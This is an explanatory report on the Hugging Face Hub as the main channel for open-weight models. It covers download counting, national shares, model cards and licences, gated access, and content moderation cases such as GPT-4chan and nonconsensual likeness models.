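# The Hugging Face Hub as the main distribution channel for open-weight AI models

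## How the Hub stores, delivers and counts models

The Hugging Face Hub is a hosting service for AI models, datasets and small apps. Anyone can publish on it or download from it. Since 2019 it has been the main channel for open-weight models, which are models whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and there are often billions of them. Anyone who has the weight files can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it and pass it on. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model.

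"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which many people in the field use, also requires detailed information about the training data, and developers publish that less often than they used to. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Many models on the Hub are also derived from other models by further training on new examples (fine-tuning), compression, or conversion to a file format that other software can read.

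Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub, started in 2016 by making a chatbot for teenagers. It turned to hosting in 2019, when it distributed versions of two early language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, for the programming framework PyTorch. Late in 2020 it rebuilt the service on Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Git handles very large files poorly, and a model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes. In 2024 the company bought the start-up XetHub and then began moving its storage to XetHub's technology, Xet.

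The number of public models on the Hub rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. In late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960. The Hub also hosts a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are browser apps that people mostly use to demonstrate models. These totals come from Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report, as cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In September 2026, software carrying an AI agent's label created about one in seven new repositories.

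### From upload to a user's machine

Each model is stored in a repository, which is a version-controlled folder. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a language model with eight billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It creates a repository and uploads the weights, usually split over several files, along with a text file, config.json, that lists the model's type and dimensions, and a model card, the page that describes the model to its users. Git records each upload as a new version, so anyone can compare versions or go back to an old one. Xet, the Hub's storage system for large files, cuts them into chunks and stores each distinct chunk once, which saves space and speeds up transfers when most of a file has stayed the same.

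A user then types the model's name into a line of Python. (If the laboratory has gated the model, the user must first log in and obtain access.) The library, typically Hugging Face's own Transformers, requests config.json, builds an empty model of the right shape, then downloads the weights and loads them into it. It also saves the files to the user's disk. The next time the program starts, the library loads the weights from that copy, but by default it first checks with the Hub whether the files have changed. Once loaded, the model runs on the user's machine without the Hub.

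Many users never download from the laboratory's repository. Sixteen gigabytes is too much for many laptops, so other people quantize the model by storing each weight in, for example, four bits instead of sixteen, which shrinks the files to roughly a quarter of their size. They often pack the result into a single file in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and upload it to their own repositories. Users of desktop apps such as LM Studio download the model from there. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, gets 39.6 million GGUF downloads a month, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 that drew on Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464%, while the total number of model repositories grew by 21.5%.

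### What counts as a download

The Hub shows a download count next to each model, and most claims about which companies or countries lead in open-weight AI rely on it. The count measures requests, and it is often hard to tell how many people those requests represent.

A repository may hold dozens of files, so if the servers counted every file, one download could be counted dozens of times. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the servers avoid this by counting only requests for a few chosen "query files". By default these are config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml. The servers count both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details about it, such as its size and version. A program that checks whether its stored copy is current can therefore add to the download count without downloading anything.

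Software libraries can register their own rules for counting downloads. For the library NeMo, every file that ends in .nemo counts. All GGUF files count, because each one is a complete model and the format isn't tied to a single library. For Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, the servers count requests for model_index.json, which the library fetches, and for weight files at the top level of the repository, which people download by hand for use in other apps. They ignore weight files in subfolders because the library fetches those straight after model_index.json, so counting them would record the same download several times.

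If a company's automated test loads a model 100 times a day and requests config.json each time, it adds 3,000 downloads in 30 days, even if nobody at the company uses the model for anything. Longpre and colleagues give the real example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep loading OPT-125M, an old model that otherwise sees very little use. But a person who fetches only the weight files from an ordinary repository may add nothing, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Someone who clones a repository with eight GGUF files (perhaps the same model at eight levels of compression) adds eight downloads.

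Download counts understate use most for the heaviest users. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, note that a firm can download a model once, copy it to its own infrastructure and never return, and that cloud services keep copies too. A model with a million daily users could in principle register only one download. Some publishers, by contrast, deliberately inflate their counts. According to AI World, which publishes statistics on the Hub, people download a model repeatedly because others read the count as a measure of performance.

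Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download. If models were counted this way, the eight GGUF files would count once. For models, the company does not remove repeat downloads by the same user, even from the figures it gives to paying publishers. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers request-level logs with scrambled user identifiers, but only as an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan and only for the publisher's own repositories. Outsiders cannot find out how many people downloaded somebody else's model.

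All-time download totals can even fall. The count for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, dropped from 19.7 million on 8 June 2026 to 18.0 million five days later. A developer reported this in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), along with falls of 3.6% and 10.4% for two other models. A Hugging Face employee replied that the issue was known and the team was working on it. So differences of a few per cent in downloads between popular models probably mean little.

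### A count with the repetition removed

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which is better data than outsiders get. Four of the nine authors work at the company. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but kept 97.6% of the downloads, about 2.2 billion. For most comparisons, they also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old when it was downloaded, because software that nobody has updated keeps requesting old models.

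Under these rules the automated test that added 3,000 downloads a month adds about 30, and after the model's first birthday it adds none.

The one-year window is the most debatable of the three steps. Longpre and colleagues argue that it catches most real use because a better or more efficient model usually appears well within a year. That seems fair for chatbots but less obviously so for embedding models, which are small models that turn text into lists of numbers so that search engines can compare texts. Companies build these models into products and leave them there. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is years old, yet theCUBE Research reports that it drew 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Some of those requests surely came from working search engines and some from forgotten test scripts, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

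With the window applied, the Hub's download history falls into three periods. Before late 2022, models from three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads. Most were small models that classify or compare text and images. The second period began with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted at home. The share of downloads going to models from companies of all kinds fell from 69% up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share going to models from individual users rose from 17% to 39%. In the third period, from late 2024, Chinese companies, above all DeepSeek and Alibaba, accounted for a growing share of downloads.

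Longpre and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists calculate by summing the squares of market shares. The index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten developers each have a tenth of the downloads, and 1 if a single developer has them all. It fell steeply as the hobbyists arrived and began to rise again in 2025.

The rise of accounts that repackage other developers' models may be the more important finding for anyone who hopes to influence what people run. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the LM Studio community account alone took 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek took 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%, so an account that mostly converts other people's models had more downloads than the two leading Chinese developers combined. With two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, the share exceeds 22%. According to AI World, one reason ordinary counts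 hide this is that LM Studio users need to download a model only once, while other software downloads the same files repeatedly.

### Few models, mostly small ones

Hugging Face's three 2026 reports on its own platform, published in March, August and November, mostly use the ordinary count. The best-known figure, from the August report, is that 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000 of 2.96 million) account for 99.2% of all downloads. Another 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

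The second number, 85.6% of models with fewer than 200 downloads, is hard to reconcile with Longpre and colleagues' findings. It implies that only about 430,000 models had reached 200 downloads by the summer of 2026. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 above that mark, even on a stricter count, and lifetime totals should grow. The two analyses must have defined lifetime downloads differently. The spring report contains a clearer error, because Hugging Face (2026) attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues, that share belongs to the 2,875 models that made the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. By any of these figures, downloads are concentrated in a tiny share of the Hub's models, but the size of that share is uncertain.

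Small models also dominate downloads. Among repositories that state the model's size, models with fewer than a billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight) account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models above 100 billion for 1%. In 2026 alone, models above 70 billion took 3%. Automated traffic distorts this breakdown most, because test scripts favour small models that load fast. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models, leaving out embedding models and image generators, and found that models with seven to nine billion parameters took a third of downloads, more than any other size range. In its spring report, Hugging Face also cited a comparison that adjusts for the number of small models on offer. Among the ten most popular models in each size class, the typical model of one to nine billion parameters drew about four times as many downloads as the typical model above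 100 billion.

Likes are votes from logged-in users, and they rank models differently from downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026. None of the 25 most downloaded models was released that year, and thirteen dated from 2022, though some of those may be older because Hugging Face did not record creation dates before then. The one-year window would remove all thirteen.

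Counts of derivatives avoid the problem of repeated requests, because somebody had to create a repository for each derivative. Qwen leads by this measure too. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen in March 2026, and Constellation Research quoted 151,448 from the summer report, 2.6 times Meta's total. By the end of November, Qwen's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网. Such counts still include models that were only converted to another format, as well as newly trained ones. Lambert and Brand excluded conversions to GGUF and a similar format for Apple computers, along with anything that had five or fewer downloads, and found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen. Spam still got through their filter and distorted the figures for June 2024.

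### How large is China's share?

Policymakers ask this question of the Hub more than most, and the published answers run from 17% to 56%.

| Count | Basis | China | United States | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created August 2024 to August 2025, one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% | 67.1% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 22.5% |
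| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | 8% |

The dates and the American share in the second row come from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The four Hugging Face employees who worked on the paper in the first row also wrote that spring report, so the gap between 17% and 41% hardly reflects a dispute between rival groups.

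Most of the difference between the two counts is in the last column. Longpre and colleagues assigned 33.8% of downloads to individual users without an affiliation and 23.8% to international or online groups. When somebody downloads DeepSeek's R1 from the LM Studio community's repository, for example, they count the download under an online group rather than China. The spring report assigns a much smaller share to everyone outside China and the United States, so it must have used a different base or assigned those accounts differently. Both counts put China ahead of the United States, with a share about 8% larger in the first and 12% larger in the second. But the 17% that Longpre and colleagues assigned to China is not a reliable measure of how much of what people download originated there, because it leaves out the repackaged copies.

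Lambert and Brand counted only prominent language models, which excludes almost all hobbyists and repackagers, and assigned each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. They removed abnormal spikes from the leading developers' data up to July 2025, but from August 2025 they added monthly changes without that filter. China's lead grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million in the unfiltered period, so some of the growth may be noise. Most of it probably isn't, since a similar shift took place on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, both open and closed. The Chinese share of the text handled there by the most used open-weight models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but rejected it as a measure because its users and its choice of models are too limited.

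Download totals are even harder to compare across counting methods than percentages are. The summer report credits Qwen alone with 2.045 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, almost as many as the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for the entire Hub over five years. Growth explains part of this, and the rest comes from counting requests rather than counting each user once a day. Companies that want an impressive figure will naturally quote requests, since that count is higher.

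All three counts also cover only the Hub's own servers. Lambert and Brand mention ModelScope, a Chinese hosting service, as another channel with meaningful traffic, so use of Chinese models inside China is probably higher than any of these figures implies.

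## Model cards, licences and gated access

To find out how a developer trained a model, or what the developer allows people to do with it, a user reads the model card. The card is a text file called README.md in the model's repository, and the Hub displays it as the model's main page. Its body is free text about the model's purpose, limits, biases, training and test results. Above the body is a header of fields that software can read. Someone who has fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on film reviews might write this header:

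```
license: apache-2.0
base_model: Qwen/Qwen3-8B
datasets:
- stanfordnlp/imdb
```

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the Hub turns these fields into links and search filters, so users can look for models by licence, training dataset or parent model. The base_model line links the new model to Qwen3-8B, and the Hub infers whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on file), a quantized copy or a merge of several models. Counts of derivatives, such as the 170,000 models built on Qwen, rely on this line and miss any model whose uploader leaves it out.

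Nobody has to confirm what an uploader writes in a model card. According to *Building a model card*, a page in Hugging Face's online course, people can publish a model without a card. Other users can propose corrections, but the repository's owner decides whether to accept them.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after commercial face-recognition systems already in use had turned out to make more errors on darker-skinned women. They wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page document stating its intended uses, the uses to avoid and, above all, test results broken down by group, for example by age, gender and skin type. They treated the licence as a minor detail and accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data. On the Hub, by contrast, the licence is a search filter,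 and none of the seven sections that Hugging Face's course recommends for a model card is specifically for results by group.

### How much the cards disclose

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata and cards of 1.86 million models. About two thirds had a card. The median card was 238 words long, but a few very long cards, including one of about 2.8 million words, raised the average to 436. A derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

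Laufer and colleagues found the template phrases only in fine-tunes and adapters, whose makers have the most to report because they have changed the model's behaviour. A short card is reasonable for a quantized copy, which should behave much like the original.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Trust the Label* that only 7.1% of models declare their training data in the datasets field. Disclosure is more common among popular models, partly because their developers describe the data elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to look up this information for the most downloaded models. They found that between 2022 and 2025, the share of downloads going to models with public training data roughly halved, while the share going to models whose developers disclosed nothing about the data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

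Some of this decline reflects the move from small research models to commercially valuable chatbots. Legal risk may also contribute, because a developer that lists its datasets is easier to sue. Jewitt and colleagues point to Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under a permissive MIT label, and to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a lawsuit over pirated copies.

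Better-documented models tend to have more downloads. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. When popularity is measured by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. The groups overlap considerably, though, and if one model is picked at random from each, the popular model has the longer card about 65% of the time.

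Wu and colleagues describe an association. Causation could easily run the other way, or there could be a common cause, since a well-funded laboratory can afford both good documentation and publicity. Their sample is also unusual. They kept only the 66,909 of 967,002 models that had at least two likes, so even their "unpopular" models had some likes. The sample also seems to contain no gated models. Their filter for gated and private repositories removed nothing, probably because an earlier step had already dropped them.

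For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, researchers tested whether documentation affects downloads by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or none. They found a moderate effect. The study also found large gaps in what cards cover. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that drafts model cards, summarises it as showing that sections on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete.

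### Licences that change from parent to derivative

Most models with a stated licence use a permissive one such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These let people use, alter and sell the model as long as they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models have mostly come with custom licences that forbid certain uses. Some other licences forbid commercial use.

Many models have no licence, which by default leaves all rights with the creator. According to a figure cited by Jewitt and colleagues, 65% of the Hub's models have no recognisable licence tag. Unlicensed models make up a smaller but growing share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that models without a documented licence accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025.

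Even a stated licence may be wrong. Laufer and colleagues checked 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When derivatives dropped Gemma's licence, for example, they most often adopted Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal trouble. Some uploaders may instead have kept the licence in their software's template without ever choosing one.

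Jewitt and colleagues traced licences along 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application on the code-hosting site GitHub. One of their examples is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a heavily downloaded embedding model. Its card gives the licence as Apache 2.0, but of the 21 datasets the card lists, nine have no declared licence and three have licences that require derivatives to keep the same terms. Applications also tend to drop restrictions on use. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, prohibits certain uses, but of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and state a licence, 314 have a different type of licence.

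These figures count changed labels, not all of which are breaches. The law is unsettled on whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. A programmer can also put an MIT licence on an application's own code while the model it loads stays under its original terms. Still, a company that reads only the label on the model it downloads may miss obligations attached to the models and datasets used to build it. Even permissive licences are often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the full licence text in only 4.2% of 4,077 models with permissive labels.

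### How a gate works

Users can ignore a licence field, but they must accept the publisher's conditions before they can download files from a gated model. The procedure below follows Hugging Face's *Gated models* documentation.

Models are ungated by default, and the author can turn on gating in the model's settings. The author can add questions to the request form, such as the user's company, country or planned use, and a checkbox for accepting the licence. Automatic approval, the default, admits everyone who submits the form. Under manual approval, the author accepts or rejects each request by hand or with a script.

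To request access to a gated model, a user opens its page in a browser, logs in and fills in a form. Submitting the form shares the user's username and email address with the model's author. Approval applies only to individuals, so each engineer at a company who wants to download the model has to apply separately. To download the files from a program, an approved user also needs an access token, a string of characters that identifies the account like a password.

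Authors can revoke access at any time and without notice, even if the approval was automatic. Users they reject cannot apply again. By October 2026, Hugging Face's *Gated models* also described an option called a reset, which ends a user's access but lets them submit a new request. This would suit an author who has changed the terms and wants everyone to agree again.

Authors can also block users in the European Union by adding one line to the header of a gated model's card. The Hub determines location from the user's IP address, so a virtual private network that routes traffic through a country outside the EU should get around the block. Hugging Face offers no equivalent setting for other regions. To exclude one, an author would have to ask applicants for their country, rely on them to answer truthfully, and reject people by hand or by script.

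### From Stable Diffusion to Llama

In August 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers required users to log in and accept a licence that banned a list of harmful uses before downloading the image generator's weights from the Hub, but nobody reviewed their requests.

Meta was stricter with LLaMA, the first model in its Llama series, in February 2023. It invited researchers to apply for access, decided case by case and prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get them through file sharing. Meta allowed most commercial use of Llama 2 that July, but people still had to request access on Meta's website before they could download the model from the Hub.

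For later versions, users can apply on the Hub itself by entering their details and accepting the licence. Meta then takes up to a few days to review the information and emails those it approves, according to *Hugging Face*, its page of instructions for downloaders. The Llama 3 licences let people use, modify and redistribute the models, but anyone who passes on a copy must include the agreement and display "Built with Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission, and a list of prohibited uses applies to everyone.

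Meta rejects some requests for access to its models. In the forum thread *Cannot download models*, one user reported that Meta had rejected their requests for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, and that their request for Llama 3.3 was pending. Each request covered a group of models, so one rejection blocked access to every model in that group.

Approval on Meta's website does not give a user access to Meta's gated models on the Hub. In the thread *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao, an academic user, had Meta's approval but still could not download the files. A reply said the two approvals were independent. In another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone wrote that Meta's staff decide on requests made through the Hub and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene. These threads show that refusals and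 mismatches happen, but not how often, and people who get access without trouble have little reason to post.

*Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that in 2024 Meta also said it would withhold future multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because of privacy law. Llama 3.2's terms accordingly gave individuals and companies based in the EU no right to use its image-reading models directly.

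### Copies outside the gate

A gate gives the publisher a record of who agreed to the terms and when. The publisher can download it as a file with each applicant's name, email address and request time, which could help it enforce its licence. The record is weaker as proof of identity, because people can open accounts with throwaway email addresses and false names.

Gates make it harder for users to get models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the Hub, counted 85 comments about permission to access models, the most of any topic in its access and licensing category. Some casual users presumably give up or choose another model, but the number is unknown.

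Revoking a user's access stops future downloads from that repository but doesn't affect files the user already has. Exoscale, a cloud company, lets customers run gated models on its servers. It needs the customer's access token only once, to import the model, and then uses its own stored copy. If the model's author later rejected that customer on the Hub, the imported copy would still run.

An approved user can also upload the files to a new repository, which will have no gate unless the user adds one. With Llama, this need not violate the licence, since Meta permits redistribution and does not require redistributors to screen anyone. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, hosts ungated copies of Llama 3.2. Someone on the forum told a user who had trouble with Meta's approval that they could find other copies if they looked.

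Longpre and colleagues ranked the models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads, and one such copy, a compressed version of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, came sixth with 1.0% of the total. WebLLM, a program that runs language models inside a web browser, fetches this copy without asking the user to log in. Meta's list of approved users therefore leaves out many people who run Llama.

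Gated models accounted for only about 3.6% of the Hub's downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. The researchers describe gating as on the rise, which is true when 2025 is compared with all earlier years combined. But most gated downloads in 2025 were of models that only require users to accept conditions, and the share of all downloads going to these models fell from 3.3% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025.

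No published count seems to exist of how many leading models of 2026 are gated, but indirect evidence suggests that few are. Most of the Hub's most popular models that autumn were Chinese, according to 凤凰网. In August, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported Hugging Face's finding that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) also noted that AMD and Nvidia had overtaken Google and Meta as the American companies with the most new open-weight models, and Meta's gate matters less as its share of new releases shrinks.

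A model can have both a permissive licence and a gate, as an example in Hugging Face's guide shows, but in practice the two rarely go together. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) records how its researchers obtained the 22 open-weight models they tested on medical evidence in June 2026. It lists the Qwen3 models, the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini as ungated downloads under permissive licences. The Llama and Gemma 2 models, and those built on them, required users to accept a custom licence, and several also required an access request.

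Some Chinese models come with extra conditions. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B for research only, according to a table in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026). Moonshot AI added its own clause to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, and Willison (2025) called the result the only "janky" licence among that summer's big Chinese releases. Neither company gated these models, so people can download them without first accepting any terms.

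## How models and datasets are removed

Whoever uploads a model to the Hub can delete it at any time, for any reason. Hugging Face can also remove a model that breaks its content policy. Copyright holders can send the company a legal notice requesting removal, and hosts usually comply because ignoring a valid notice could make them liable for the infringement.

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks it, had recorded no changes by 21 October 2026. The policy bans "Sexual Content used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" and "unlawful, defamatory, fraudulent, or intentionally deceptive" content, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The restricted categories also include any sexual content involving minors, other people's private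 information and material that infringes intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face also tells uploaders to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate child abuse or pro-terror material, in a clause that ConductAtlas files under rules for Australian users. The company reserves the right to act on content outside the listed categories as machine learning changes. An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email the company's legal department or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

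Most of these rules would suit a social network, but they are harder to apply to models. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, give two reasons. First, models can contain content, because a generator may memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, some of which may be illegal to distribute. Second, models are tools that can serve opposite purposes. A model that writes hate speech can power a harassment campaign or help researchers build a filter against one. Moderators can't judge a model by reading its weights, as they could a post, so they have to run it or rely on its name, card and sample images.

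Hugging Face automatically scans uploaded files for viruses, for passwords and access keys left in by mistake, and for dangerous code in pickle files, an older format for weights that can run commands when opened. The scans do not check what a model can be used for, so a model that writes ransomware or undresses people in photographs will pass if its own files are safe to open.

### Reports and lesser measures

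Under Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, any user can report a repository from a menu on its page, choosing "ethical issue", "legal issue", "not working" or "other". The Hub then opens a public discussion on the repository. That may work for a broken model, but a woman who finds a model of herself may not want to discuss it publicly. She can email the company's safety team instead.

Some measures restrict access to a repository without deleting it. The mildest is a "not for all audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of the page until the visitor clicks to view it. The author can add the tag, and other users can propose it, as Impulse2000 did for one repository in *Add not-for-all-audiances tag to comply with HF guidelines*. Hugging Face can also disable a demo, gate access to a model, or block the files while leaving the page up.

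Staff sometimes negotiate with the owners of Spaces. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, flagged a Space after a private report about its picture gallery but let the owner keep editing it. To have the Space reinstated, the owner had to remove the offending pictures or add safeguards, then reply to the message. In another case, no-mad had received several reports and asked the owner to add safeguards before the company took any action. No-mad acknowledged that the owner might not control how people used the Space, but still held the owner responsible for keeping it within the law and the Hub's rules.

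### GPT-4chan

The company improvised several of these measures in June 2022, when it had no content policy covering the case. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned the open-weight language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a section of 4chan known for far-right hate. He let the bot post there more than 30,000 times, then put the model, GPT-4chan, on the Hub with a public demo.

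The argument took place on the model's discussion page. KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, accepted that someone might build and test such a model but asked why Kilcher had released it unfiltered. A doctor who worked on safety research wrote that no ethics board would allow researchers to expose teenagers to this material without consent. She wanted applicants to register and describe their research, as they do for some medical datasets. A defender of the model asked for an example of a concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-J or a list of swear words.

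Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined the discussion three days after the upload. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the company would keep the model online if the model card and Kilcher's video warned about its problems and the demo was removed. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model, which had outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. He took that result as evidence of the test's limitations.

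Several users objected that he was restricting the demo rather than the weights. The demo produced one reply at a time, while anyone with the weights could automate thousands of posts, and people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times. Hugging Face then rushed to release a gating feature it had been working on and applied it to GPT-4chan. Staff eventually blocked access completely, according to Gorwa and Veale. One user who opposed the restrictions posted links to a copy of the weights on the Internet Archive and the remaining files on GitHub.

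### The singing Xi Jinping

A year later, Hugging Face had a fuller set of rules. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) named consent as a core value that applies both to what users see and to how content on the Hub represents people.

Gorwa and Veale drew attention to an early test of that principle. Hugging Face had removed two models that simulated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. One was called "XiJinPing_Singing", and the other's name alluded to Winnie the Pooh, a common joke about Xi. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that one of the company's co-founders had removed one of the models on the grounds that the underlying software's terms forbade political uses and Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent.

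404 Media then found models on the Hub that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. The licence argument might not have applied to those models if they used different software, but the impersonation argument did unless Biden had consented. The removals looked worse because China had recently blocked the Hub, which Hugging Face called "regrettable", and 404 Media asked whether the company was treating Xi as a special case. Hugging Face may also have removed only the Xi models because somebody reported them and nobody reported the Biden ones.

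### The likeness models from Civitai

People who wanted an image generator adapted to depict a real person used to go mainly to Civitai, another model-sharing site. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found more than 34,000 of these likeness models, most of them on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The models are typically LoRAs, a type of adapter for a general image generator. A user can make one from as few as 20 photographs in 15 minutes, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

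The Hub makes up a small part of that total partly because of how the researchers searched. Civitai had a "Celebrity" tag, so they could collect everything that carried it, but the Hub had no equivalent. To compare the two sites, Hawkins and colleagues searched for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, filtered out rarely used ones, and labelled the remaining 5,158 on the Hub and 10,191 on Civitai by hand. They judged each model by its name and description, so they could misjudge a model if its uploader wasn't candid about it.

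Uploaders soon began to hide what their models were. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 such models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to try to save the models, and some shared a program for copying them to the Hub in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models there. Their pages had names like "LORA" or "Test model", and searching the Hub for a celebrity's name did not find them. A separate website matched each deleted Civitai model to its copies on the Hub.

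404 Media traced them with a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich. The list included each file's SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash, so Hugging Face could use hashes to catch re-uploads of known files. A slightly changed file would get past the check, but most of these uploaders wanted to preserve the originals.

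It is less clear whether all 5,000 broke the rules. As 404 Media pointed out, the content policy does not explicitly forbid models of real people, and a model produces sexual pictures only when someone prompts it to. Two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might have used those for satire. But the vast majority depicted female celebrities, and they came from a site whose users mostly made pornography.

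Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* covers less ambiguous cases. The news site found dozens of models whose file names made their pornographic purpose clear, and one that made sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. That model had been on the Hub for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model in its article. The company removed some but left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress made at 15. It did not ban the main uploaders.

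Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported similar tools aimed at members of Congress and a senior American judge.

### The AI Forensics test

Likeness models are files that people mostly run on their own computers. Hugging Face has more responsibility for Spaces, because many of them run on its servers. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of Spaces that edit images.

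In the finding that got the most coverage, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that the Hub's default ranking placed highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same pose and face "but topless". Seven produced the image. The Verge's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children* contrasted this with Gemini and ChatGPT, which have safeguards against such requests. The test shows that a user needed no technical skill or trick wording, since these were ordinary, highly ranked image editors, but nine models and one prompt are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the Hub.

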